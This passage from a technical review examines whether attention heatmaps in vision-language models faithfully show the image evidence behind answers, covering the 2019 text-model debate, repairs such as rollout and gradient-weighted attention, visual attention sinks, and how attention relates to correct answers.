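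Later work supports this. On Qwen3-VL-4B, *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a negligible loss of accuracy when the last token cannot attend to the image in any layer. In *What's in the Image?* (2024), a model still named the main objects in the picture and some of their spatial relations when its generated words had no access to the image tokens. It stopped giving meaningful answers when the query text had no access to the image tokens. These experiments show that the models can do without the direct route from the image to the tokens that produce the answer, but not that they normally ignore it, because a model may reroute information when one path is blocked, as *Pathways* points out. Even so, an attention map drawn from the last text token, like Sadanandan and Behzadan's for chest X-rays, may show a route that matters little and omit the one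 that carried the evidence.

What happens after the attention step can also limit a source's effect. A transformer layer adds the attention output to the token's existing hidden state through a residual connection. If that hidden state is large and the addition small, even the most heavily weighted source changes little. The feed-forward step then transforms the sum in ways that attention weights do not describe. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) analyzed 15 models in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention* and concluded that attention mostly rearranges information that is already present, while the feed-forward steps introduce new directions into the hidden states.

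Finally, averaging over heads hides differences in both their weights and what they pass on. Suppose one head has a weight of 0.9 on the object and 0.1 on the wall, and three others have the reverse. The averaged map shows 0.30 on the object and 0.70 on the wall. But if the wall's value vectors are close to zero in all four heads, nearly everything they pass on comes from the object, most of it through the first head.

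### The 2019 debate over text models

Researchers argued about these problems in text models before vision-language models were common. Most of these text models were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and compute a hidden state for each position. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the hidden states, and a classifier turned the average into a prediction. Researchers often highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reason for the prediction.

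Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions for treating attention weights as an explanation of a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They checked the first condition by deleting words one at a time and by computing gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. For film reviews, the rank correlation of attention was about 0.37 with the gradients and 0.30 with the effects of deletion, where 1 is perfect agreement. For posts about hockey and baseball, both correlations were 0.14 or less. The gradients and deletion effects generally agreed better with each other than with attention.

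For the second condition, they changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the prediction. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they usually found some. In one negative review, the model had put most of its attention on the word "waste". When they moved that weight to "was", the predicted score stayed at 0.01. There were exceptions, such as hospital records that indicated diabetes. A few words in these records identified the diagnosis, and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

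The attention formula helps explain why shuffling the weights can have so little effect. If every position has the same value vector *v*, the weighted average is *v* whatever the weights are, because they sum to 1. A recurrent network does not make the vectors identical, but it can spread information about "waste" over the hidden states of many neighboring words, so that attention to any of them retrieves it. Jain and Wallace suspected something like this. In a simpler model that processed each word on its own, the correlation between attention weights and gradients for film reviews rose to about 0.65.

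Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set aside the original words and tested only whether the weights ranked the hidden states by importance to the prediction. They erased chosen weights by setting them to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and ran the classifier again. In their main models, which weighted the sentences of a document, erasing the top weight usually had more effect than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the decision, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer. Redundancy is probably part of the reason, since several sentences in a question about sport can reveal the topic.

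They then erased weights in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. Ranking by gradients often took fewer erasures than ranking by attention. In every model whose hidden states mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In models without that mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing is a large part of the problem.

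Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding that attention correlates poorly with other measures, but objected to the experiments with substitute weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and picked new weights for each text separately. When a review has 179 words and the output is a single number, this leaves a lot of freedom to find different weights that give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair test must train a whole model, with one set of parameters for all texts, to make the same predictions with different attention. They also wanted evidence that the task requires attention, and a measure of how much attention varies between ordinary training runs.

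They excluded two of the news datasets because models with equal weights on every word did almost as well as models with learned weights (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes records, attention already varied a good deal between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so very different substitute weights were less remarkable there. On the remaining datasets, they could train models that matched the original predictions with different attention, but the attention differed less than Jain and Wallace had found.

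In their most interesting experiment, they tested whether the weights were useful outside the original model by giving them to a simple classifier that saw each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, the classifier scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 when it learned its own, 0.503 with the substitute weights and 0.404 with equal ones. The substitute weights also did much worse than the originals on film reviews, but equally well on anemia records.

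The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that very different heatmaps can accompany the same prediction, so a heatmap alone cannot show that the highlighted words were responsible for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed this for some tasks, but added that learned weights still carry information about which words matter. They also pointed out that someone who wants a plausible explanation can accept several heatmaps, while someone who wants a faithful one cannot settle for a heatmap when others explain the prediction equally well. Faithfulness is the relevant standard for anyone overseeing a model.

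*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) raises a more practical objection. It questions why anyone would use attention to score how important each part of an input is to a prediction when other methods exist for exactly that purpose. Xi and colleagues have since run something close to the equal-weights test on vision-language models. They replaced some of the learned attention weights with preset values or random noise, and on most datasets the models did about as well as before or better. Unchanged average accuracy does not prove that each answer stayed the same, but where a model works as well with noise as with the learned weights, a map of those weights can explain very little about its decisions.

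### Repairs

Researchers have proposed several ways to make attention a better measure of influence, and each accounts for some of the reasons a large weight can have a small effect.

The simplest correction is to plot the length of each contribution, $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, instead of the weight, as Kobayashi and colleagues suggest. This accounts for short value vectors, including those of tokens that collect spare weight. It does not detect contributions that cancel, and it covers only one attention step at a time. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the calculation to the residual connection and the rescaling of hidden states that follows it. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) adds the feed-forward step. That step changed the mixture of inputs considerably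 in some layers, but the residual connection and rescaling around it weakened the effect.

Attention rollout, from Abnar and Zuidema, deals with mixing across layers. It first averages the weights over heads. To allow for the residual connection, it assumes that half of each token's new hidden state comes from its old one and half from attention:

$$\hat{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Here *A* is the table of averaged weights and *I* is the identity matrix, which represents each token's link to itself. Rollout then multiplies these tables layer by layer. If patch B gives patch A a weight of 0.6 in the first layer, and the last token gives patch B a weight of 0.5 in the second, halving these weights gives 0.3 and 0.25, so this path adds 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 to patch A's score. The score is the sum over all paths, including those through the question's tokens.

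But rollout treats every weight as a share of information, whatever the value vector, and it assumes an even split between old and new information, which may be far off in a given layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" only to describe the rollout calculation, not how the hidden states actually change. The map is also the same whichever answer one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn that in models where tokens can draw only on earlier ones, which include most vision-language models, rollout gives too much weight to the start of the sequence unless one corrects for this. This bias may partly explain why rollout did so badly on Sadanandan and Behzadan's X-rays.

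Gradient-weighted attention brings in the answer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each weight by its gradient, meaning the rate at which the score *s* of a chosen answer rises as that weight rises. From the formula for the attention step, the product is

$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot \alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$$

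where $g_i$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the head's output. So the method takes the token's whole contribution, length and direction included, and measures how far it points toward the answer. Everything that happens later in the network, including the feed-forward steps, enters through $g_i$. Chefer and colleagues drop the negative products, average the rest over heads and accumulate the result across layers much as rollout does. A head that has no bearing on the answer then adds almost nothing to the average.

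This repair addresses more of the reasons than the other two, but a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. When a model is already certain, small changes may have no effect even though removing the patch would change the answer. Dropping the negative products also removes evidence against the answer from the map. For the two contributions that canceled, (0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0), the map would show the one that favored the answer and hide the other.

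| Reason for the gap | Value length | Rollout | Gradient-weighted attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors differ in length | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contributions differ in direction | No | No | Partly |
| Spare weight has to go somewhere | If it falls on short vectors | No | If it does not affect the answer |
| Image tokens mix across layers | No | Approximately | Approximately |
| Information travels through the question | No | Approximately | Approximately |
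| Residual and feed-forward steps | In the extended versions | Residual only, as a fixed half | For small changes |
| Heads differ | If one adds up their vectors first | No | Yes |

None of the three undoes the mixing in the vision encoder unless someone applies it there as well.

A recent method, VTRACE, combines several of these ideas for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with the transformed value vectors and subtract the average vector of all image tokens or all text tokens, which leaves what is particular to each token. They then measure how far each token's contribution points in the same direction as the total update, and add up all the chains of such steps that lead from an input token to the output. In one example, where a police officer's cap was important evidence, the cap's patch ranked 164th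 of 176 by direct contributions alone, 51st by the single strongest chain, and 2nd by all chains together. Many of these chains ran through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge".

The last step of VTRACE compares image tokens with text tokens without using attention. Yuan and colleagues blank out all the tokens of each kind and measure how much less likely the model's response becomes. The rest of the method still leaves out the feed-forward steps. It also averages the contributions over layers before linking them into chains, so it counts some chains that the model could not have followed, such as a step in layer 20 that feeds into one in layer 5.

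## Attention sinks in images

In many attention maps, some of the brightest patches stay bright whatever the question is. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few patches are bright for both "knife" and "cup", although they show neither object. Kang and colleagues call these patches visual attention sinks, after the tokens that receive spare attention in text. A viewer who doesn't know about them may conclude that the model used the background to answer a question about a knife.

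### Earlier findings in text and image models

Xiao and colleagues described attention sinks in language models in 2023. According to Kang and colleagues' summary of this research, tokens with little meaning, such as the marker that opens the sequence, a full stop or a line break, receive a large share of the attention in any text. Later studies traced this to extremely large values in a few entries of these tokens' hidden states. Like the separator in BERT, these tokens contribute little to the output.

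Darcet, Oquab and colleagues reported something similar in vision transformers, the usual vision encoders, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023). Some patches in uninformative parts of the background had hidden states with an unusually large norm (the length of the vector). They concluded that the network was using the tokens for these patches as scratch space for its own computations. They then trained the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, that do not stand for any part of the image. The large norms disappeared from the patches, and the attention maps became smoother. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes a way to remove the large norms without retraining, by editing the neurons that create them.

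The visual sinks of a vision-language model could therefore come from its vision encoder or from its language model.

### The same patches for every word

Kang and colleagues found that two of the 4,096 entries in a LLaVA-1.5-7B hidden state, 1415 and 2533, were extremely large in the irrelevant bright patches but not in the relevant ones. The same two entries are extremely large in the marker that opens the text, which is the usual text sink of LLaMA-2, the language model inside LLaVA. The entries differ between models (they are 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B, for example), but in each model that Kang and colleagues checked, the visual sinks and the text sink had extreme values in the same entries. The language model apparently treats certain image tokens much as it treats the opening marker. In LLaVA, the extreme values appear in the second layer and persist to the last.

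Most visual sinks lie in the background, as do most image tokens in a typical photograph. In one collection of photographs, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. In another, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%. A viewer therefore can't use a bright patch's position to tell whether it is a sink.

To test whether LLaVA-1.5-7B relies on its sinks, Kang and colleagues masked them so that no text token could attend to them, then asked the model whether various objects were present in photographs. Its performance hardly changed, but it dropped markedly when they masked the same number of random image tokens instead.

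The comparison with random tokens has two problems. Kang and colleagues drew new random tokens for each layer, so over 32 layers the random mask covered many different patches, while the sink mask covered mostly the same few. They also point out that forcing attention weights to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which can disturb it whichever patches are masked. These problems make it hard to say why the random mask did so much damage. They matter less for the main result, because the sink mask did very little damage even though it also forced weights to zero.

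### Giving the spare attention to the rest of the image

If the attention on sinks does nothing, moving it to the rest of the image might improve the model. Kang and colleagues tested this with a method that needs no training. It first selects heads that seem to deal with the image, meaning those with at least 0.2 of their attention on the image and most of that on tokens other than visual sinks. In these heads, it takes 60% of the attention from every sink, in both the text and the image, and divides it among the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

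Suppose a head puts 0.50 of its attention on the opening marker, 0.05 on visual sinks and 0.45 on the rest of the image. The marker and visual sinks together hold 0.55, and the method moves 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 of this to the rest of the image. That leaves 0.20 on the marker, 0.02 on the visual sinks and 0.78 on the rest of the image. A patch's attention rises from 0.09 to 0.156, for example.

The method improved scores on every benchmark they tried, usually by a small amount:

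| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about photographs) | 62.0 → 63.5 | 64.5 → 64.7 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 50.0 → 53.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 |
| POPE (is this object present?) | 84.8 → 85.9 | 87.5 → 88.2 |

Some of the gains may be slightly overstated, because Kang and colleagues chose the method's settings using a tenth of the questions from some of the benchmarks used to measure them.

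When Kang and colleagues applied the method to every head instead of only the selected ones, LLaVA could no longer produce an answer and scored 0.0 on all three benchmarks used for this test. They explain that the method disrupts some heads whose functions are unrelated to the image. The opening marker is probably a large part of the reason. Heads with nothing useful to collect can put their attention weight on it, but the method moves most of that weight onto image tokens, whose content the heads then add to the hidden states. The model can therefore depend on a sink even if the sink carries no information.

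### What turns an image token into a sink

The extreme entries mark the sinks in LLaVA, but they don't explain why so many different words attend to them. Zhang, Martin and colleagues looked for the explanation in the keys in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026). They studied ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4 families. Most of their measurements use V\*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. In each photograph, a box marks the object and covers only 0.3% to 0.4% of the image tokens.

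An image token counted as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times an equal share of the attention on the image. Qwen3-VL turns one of these photographs into about 3,300 tokens, so an equal share is 0.03% and a sink has at least 3%. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they held between 24% and 81% of the attention on the image in seven of the ten models, and at most 12% in the other three. Replacing the question with a generic prompt left the set of sinks in the late layers largely the same.

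The language model seems to strongly influence whether a system has strong sinks. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder, but the first uses the language model Qwen2.5 and the second uses Qwen3. Sinks held 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second. The language model can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smallest models built on Qwen3 have only weak sinks.

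#### The direction of the key

The key of a text sink gives a high attention score with almost any query, so it works like a fixed bonus. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an image token would attract attention in the same way if its key pointed in the same direction. They measured this with

$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert \, \lVert k_t - \bar{k} \rVert}$$

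where $k_j$ is the key of image token *j*, $k_t$ the key of the text sink and $\bar{k}$ the average key of all image tokens. Subtracting the average removes whatever the image keys have in common. The result is 1 if the two keys then point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated.

In Qwen3-VL-8B and 4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, the median value for sinks was between 0.95 and 1.00. Tokens on the object in question had values close to 0, although a viewer would expect them to attract attention. In all seven models with strong sinks, a randomly chosen sink had a higher value than a randomly chosen ordinary image token at least 99% of the time. The norm of the hidden state, which extreme entries increase, also distinguished sinks well in some models but failed in the two smaller Gemma-4 models.

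#### Removing and creating sinks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the direction causes the attention by editing keys in one layer of each of four models, using 20 photographs. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the tokens whose keys pointed toward the text sink's key received 68% of the image attention. Their share fell to zero when the researchers removed that direction from the keys, but was still 66% when they removed a random direction instead.

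The researchers then created sinks by giving the text sink's key to eight random image tokens that had received almost no attention. In Qwen3-VL-8B, those eight tokens then received 97% of the attention on the image. Across the four models, the figure was 91% to 97%. Random keys of the same length drew at most 9%, once the researchers had allowed for a general offset in Pixtral's keys.

This test makes a patch dominate the map without changing what the patch shows. That is unsurprising given the softmax formula, but the experiment demonstrates that trained models have a direction with this effect and that their natural sinks use it.

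### Two maps for nearly the same answers

Zhang and colleagues next removed the sinks from every layer and checked what happened to the map and to the answers. Their edit changes the key of each image token for which $\tilde{c}_j$ is above 0.5:

$$k_j \leftarrow k_j - \left(k_j \cdot \hat{u} - m\right)\hat{u}$$

Here $\hat{u}$ is the direction of the text sink's key, and *m* is the median of $k \cdot \hat{u}$ over all image tokens. The edited key points toward the text sink no more than a typical image key does. Queries and values stay the same, so the patch keeps its content and loses only the extra attention it attracted. If more than 2% of the image tokens in a layer pass the threshold, the method leaves that layer unchanged.

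The median matters in Pixtral because its image keys generally point away from the text sink, so a key with no component in the text sink's direction would still stand out. In one layer, the sink kept half of its attention when the researchers set the component to zero and lost all of it when they set it to the median.

| Model | Brightest image token on the target | Accuracy | Answers that stayed the same |
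|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% | 97% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28% → 23% | 68% → 61% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% | 85% |

The figures for the brightest token are averages over several layers. In the first four models, the edit changed the maps a great deal and the answers very little. The original maps of Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that it never looked mainly at the object it was asked about, while the edited maps suggest that it did so about half the time. Yet the model gave the same answer to 99% of the questions, with the same accuracy. Two very different maps are therefore compatible with nearly the same behavior, and neither map alone can reveal what the behavior depended on.

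This is a stronger demonstration than Jain and Wallace's experiments with text models, in which they searched for new attention weights for each text. Zhang and colleagues applied one rule to all images and checked word probabilities as well as the final answer. In the first four models, the probabilities for the first word hardly changed, and in two of them the probabilities stayed close to the originals over reasoning of up to 192 tokens.

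#### Where the attention went

The attention from the image sinks went back to the text sink, whose share of the question's attention rose from 57% to 67% in Qwen3-VL-8B. The object received no more attention than before, and became the brightest spot only because the image sinks were no longer brighter. The paper's title calls these sinks "borrowed" because they take attention that would otherwise go to the text sink.

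The answers stayed the same because these sinks add very little to the attention output. At the layer where they were strongest, they received 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length. Their value vectors were less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and pointed in much the same direction as the text sink's, so the text sink already supplied what little they added.

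#### Is the edited map any better?

After cleaning, the map's brightest token falls more often inside a box that people drew. This makes the map more plausible, but it does not establish Zhang and colleagues' stronger claim that the map is again a record of where the model looks. To show that the map is faithful, they would have to alter the bright areas and see whether the model's answers changed.

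The edit isn't always needed to get a plausible map. At layer 30 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers, where the sinks are strongest, the brightest token was never on the target. At the model's best layer, it was on the target in 80% of the photographs without any edit. *SAGE* (2026) similarly reports that attention in early and late layers concentrates on the same regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with it. Choosing a layer therefore matters as much as removing sinks, at least in models like Qwen3-VL. Choosing a different layer would not have helped in Pixtral, where one sink was the brightest token at every layer.

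Attention to the target also varied between heads. Heads that gave most of their image attention to sinks gave the target less than an equal share, while heads that gave less than half to sinks could give the target 10 to 30 times an equal share. Averaging over all heads mixes these two groups.

Deleting the brightest tokens from the map works less well than the key edit, because brightness alone does not distinguish a sink from a good match. In the later half of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers, after every token with more than 100 times an equal share of attention was blanked, the brightest remaining token was on the target in 20% of the photographs, compared with 45% after the key edit. In InternVL3-8B, which has hardly any sinks, blanking lowered the figure from 62% to 50%, because 85% of the tokens it removed were on the target.

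In Qwen3-VL-2B, the key edit lowered accuracy by seven points, apparently because it created a new sink in the second layer that received nearly 1,000 times the attention it would get if attention were spread equally. When the researchers edited only the last three quarters of the layers, accuracy was 65%, about the same as the 66% from a second run of the unedited model.

### Sinks that carry a summary of the scene

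Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Sink or Not to Sink* that some visual sinks are useful. In the vision encoder of LLaVA-7B, most image vectors have a norm below 60, but three to five per image have a norm above 100. These are the high-norm patches that Darcet and colleagues described. The language model gives each of them about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token, though nothing in the design forces it to.

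Inside the language model, these encoder sinks have large values in entries 982, 2494 and 3263. Sinks that form in the language model itself have large values in entries 1415 and 2533, which Kang and colleagues used. Luo and colleagues therefore suspect that earlier work mixed up the effects of the two kinds of sink.

To find out what the encoder sinks contain, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the encoder's vectors for ordinary photographs. One set received the average of the sinks, and the other the average of five random non-sink tokens.

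| What the probe had to predict | Encoder sinks | Other tokens | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object (10 options) | 86.5% | 51.2% | 10% |
| Brightness (4 levels) | 65.3% | 36.1% | 25% |
| Number of objects (1 to 4) | 55.5% | 44.7% | 25% |
| Quarter of the image the object is in | 31.0% | 29.5% | 25% |

The sinks contain a good deal of information about what the picture shows but very little about where things are. A background patch can hold this summary because every patch in the encoder can draw on every other, so an encoder sink's position on a heatmap has little to do with where its information came from in the picture. If the model relies on a sink, the bright patch does mark a token that affects the answer, but someone who inspects that patch of the photograph won't find the evidence there.

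A probe shows only that information is present. To see whether the language model can use it, Luo and colleagues gave the model only the encoder sinks or only the other image tokens. They tested 600 image-question pairs, sorted with the help of ratings from GPT-4o. With the sinks alone, the model did well on what they call global tasks, which involve visually simple images. It did better with the other tokens on local tasks, which combine complex images with questions about details.

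So a handful of image tokens can be enough for some questions. Their contribution is harder to determine because the questions came from collections that include science and mathematics problems, which a model can sometimes answer from the text alone. Running the test without any image tokens would show how often that happened.

Luo and colleagues also moved the encoder sinks to the front of the image tokens so that the tokens after them could use the summary. This raised scores on MathVista, a benchmark of math problems with pictures, by 0.4 to 1.8 points in four models. The gains are small, but they are consistent with the sinks containing something useful.

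The information in an encoder sink may depend on the encoder. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) studied vision transformers trained on unlabeled images. In these models, high-norm patches were associated more with structure and texture, while registers were associated more with the meaning of the scene.

### How far the two kinds of sink reconcile the findings

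Kang et al. and Zhang et al. removed sinks and saw little change, but Luo et al. found sinks that a model can use. They may have studied different tokens, which would explain much of the conflict. Sinks that form in the language model attract attention by the same mechanism as the opening marker and pass on very little information. Those that form in the encoder already contain a summary of the scene when they enter the language model.

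LLaVA's encoder sinks receive, on average, about seven times as much attention as ordinary tokens. Zhang and colleagues counted an image token as a sink only if it received at least 100 times an equal share of attention at the model's peak layer, which would exclude most encoder sinks of the usual strength. They tested newer models and not LLaVA, so those models may contain encoder sinks that the key edit did not change.

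In *When Sinks Help or Hurt*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined both kinds of sink in the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. Using computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, they trained probes to predict the number, size, color and shape of the objects. Both kinds of sink contained more information about the scene than ordinary tokens did, especially in the early and middle layers. The advantage was largest for the number of objects, which no single patch can reveal.

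A probe can find a lot of information in a language-model sink even when the sink contributes little to other tokens. A plausible explanation is that the probe has access to the whole hidden state, whereas other tokens receive only the value vector, which can be very short in a sink. This explanation is unproven because it combines measurements from different models.

Choi and colleagues also tested whether encoder sinks affect the answers. They changed the balance of attention between the sinks and all other image tokens by multiplying each group's keys by a different number, in only one layer at a time. On questions about fine detail, the best setting improved accuracy by up to 6.5 percentage points. On questions about the overall scene, even the best setting lowered accuracy, by up to 4.3 points. The balance evidently affects accuracy, and the best balance depends on the question.

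These numbers probably overstate the effect. Choi and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the best of 11 settings for each task and layer. Every setting also shrank some of the keys, which may explain part of the loss on questions about the overall scene. When they trained a small module to choose the balance in one layer, the average gain on the same benchmark was at most about one point. Treating the language-model sinks as a separate group helped only for particular tasks and layers, which fits the view that these sinks matter less.

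### Gemma-4 depends on its sinks

The distinction between encoder sinks and language-model sinks doesn't cover every case. The three Gemma-4 models have strong sinks whose keys point toward the text sink's key, although less closely than in the other families. These sinks have a large effect on the models' computations, even though the direction of their keys suggests they should be harmless.

Most layers of Gemma-4 use a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of tokens just before it. A photograph from V\* takes up about 1,080 tokens at the usual setting, so in these layers the question's tokens can't attend to the text sink, which comes before the image. A few image tokens receive the attention instead. In the layers without a window, where the question's tokens can attend to the text sink, no image token receives a large share.

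Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the image to 261 tokens, so that the whole prompt fitted inside the window. The text before the image then received 37% to 49% of the attention in these layers, up from none. Attention to the strongest image token fell by about two thirds or more. The attention spread over the earlier text rather than concentrating on the text sink. Shrinking the image also makes it coarser, which could have contributed to the change, but the result fits the idea that Gemma-4's image tokens receive attention that would otherwise go to text outside the window.

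Unlike the sinks in Qwen3-VL, these stand-ins have value vectors of ordinary length. At the layer where they are strongest, their combined contribution is as long as the whole attention output or slightly longer, because other contributions partly cancel it. Removing the stand-ins' contribution greatly changes the output's direction. The key edit changed the probabilities for the first word much more in Gemma-4-12B than in the other families. The KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities don't change, was 0.531, compared with 0.004 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The edit had a much smaller effect on Gemma-4-12B with another set of photographs, and Zhang and colleagues have not found out why.

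Gemma-4 is said to read its image sinks. It certainly depends on them, but they might supply either information about the photograph or a nearly constant vector that later layers have learned to use. One could test this by replacing a sink's value vector with the average from many other photographs. If the answers stayed the same, the model would need the sink but not its information about the photograph.

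A bright background patch looks the same in a heatmap whether it is almost irrelevant to the computation, as in Qwen3-VL, or essential to it, as in Gemma-4.

### Why redistribution helped in one study and not in the other

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of Kang and colleagues' redistribution on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it increased attention on the object in question by up to 2.6 times. Accuracy stayed about the same in both models, and the edit disturbed the output more than removing the sinks had. If these models had needed more attention on the object, their answers should have improved.

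The two experiments took the extra attention from different places. Kang and colleagues took it from text sinks as well as visual ones, so the image as a whole received more. Zhang and colleagues only moved attention from one part of the image to another. For the example head, with 0.50 on the opening marker, 0.05 on visual sinks and 0.45 on the rest of the image, their method could raise the share on the rest of the image to 0.50 at most, compared with 0.78 for Kang and colleagues' method. It also left attention on the text sink in place, which may explain why they could apply it to every head without the collapse that Kang and colleagues saw.

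They also made the change at different times. Kang and colleagues redistributed attention throughout, including while the model was writing its answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues did so only while the model processed the prompt. The two groups also tested different models and questions. Kang and colleagues gained 1.5 points on GQA with LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 0.2 with the newer Qwen2-VL-7B, so perhaps even newer models had little left to gain. V\*'s questions are about tiny objects, and more attention to the image tokens doesn't help if they lack the necessary detail.

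Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The source of the attention seems most likely to explain the collapse, while the small and shrinking gains could have several causes.

Kan et al. (2026) took the idea further in *RAR*, training models to direct attention to relevant regions while thinning out the heads dominated by sinks. They report larger gains than ordinary fine-tuning on 20 benchmarks. Their design keeps one shared head to preserve the overall context of the image, which would make sense if sinks carry some useful information. But training can also change what image tokens contain and how later layers use them, so these gains do not show that the change in attention improved the answers.

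## Does attention to the right region go with a right answer?

The experiments on sinks changed a model's attention and checked whether its answers changed. Other researchers leave the model unchanged, record its attention and answers, and compare the attention maps for right and wrong answers. If the maps differed enough, people could use them to detect mistakes, even if the maps didn't show which evidence caused an answer.

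Much of this work uses AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a measure of how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the first group has a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the second, with ties counting half. Suppose two right answers have attention scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

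Attention can be very good at separating patches inside the evidence region from those outside it, yet no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Wrong answers with attention on the evidence

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models questions about text in images, such as scanned documents, receipts, infographics and photographs of signs. The questions come from VisualCoT, a collection in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each answer. The models were two sizes each of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

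The measure, computed for each layer, is the average attention per token in a region divided by the average over the whole input. A value of 0.6 means that a token in the region gets 60% as much attention as an average token. In the later layers of all six models, tokens inside the box received more attention than image tokens outside it, even when the answer was wrong.

The paper shows this in charts and gives no number for the gap between right and wrong answers. It reports AUROC scores for how well attention separates patches inside the box from those outside, but these combine right and wrong answers. On photographs that contain text, the best layers scored 0.92 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.80 in Gemma-3-4B. LLaVA's best layers were 14 to 19 of 32, about the middle, although the paper calls the best layers deep. Qwen's were closer to the output, and Gemma had a good layer every few layers.

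*Magnifying What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result for models that read long texts as images. Attention to the evidence changed across the layers in the same way for right and wrong answers. It was slightly lower for wrong answers, most visibly in two GLM models, but still clearly higher than attention to the rest of the image.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from a radiology developer, reports a similar pattern using attribution maps instead of raw attention weights. On a set of chest X-rays, the highlighted region was correct in 90.2% of cases and the answer was correct in 61.2%. So at least 29% of all cases combined a correct region with a wrong answer. These made up at least 74% of the wrong answers, and a doctor would have found their maps reassuring.

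The developer takes the high hit rate as evidence of genuine visual grounding, because the model attended to the right region even when it didn't give the expected answer. That counts against the idea that the map merely follows the answer. But as with GazeX, a map might also score well just by marking each finding's usual location. Either way, the map is a poor warning of error, because it usually marks the right region even when the model answers incorrectly.

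### Did the model perceive the evidence?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often "perceive" the evidence but fail to use it, which they call "seeing but not believing". They suggest that the language model may rely too heavily on associations between words, or may neglect parts of its input, as text models sometimes do with documents supplied to them. In one example, a model's attention was on the right part of the picture, but it still added "nano receiver" to its answer about a Logitech product. Liu and colleagues think the phrase came from its training text, where "nano receiver" often occurs with "Logitech".

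Attention alone cannot show that the model perceived anything. A large weight on the token for a price on a receipt means the token's key matched the query well. That match could reflect something as general as "a number near the bottom", and the token may not contain enough detail to tell a 3 from an 8. The model would then have failed at perception, even though it found the right place. Human decision errors are ambiguous in the same way. Liu and colleagues caution that attention may not fully capture how a model locates evidence.

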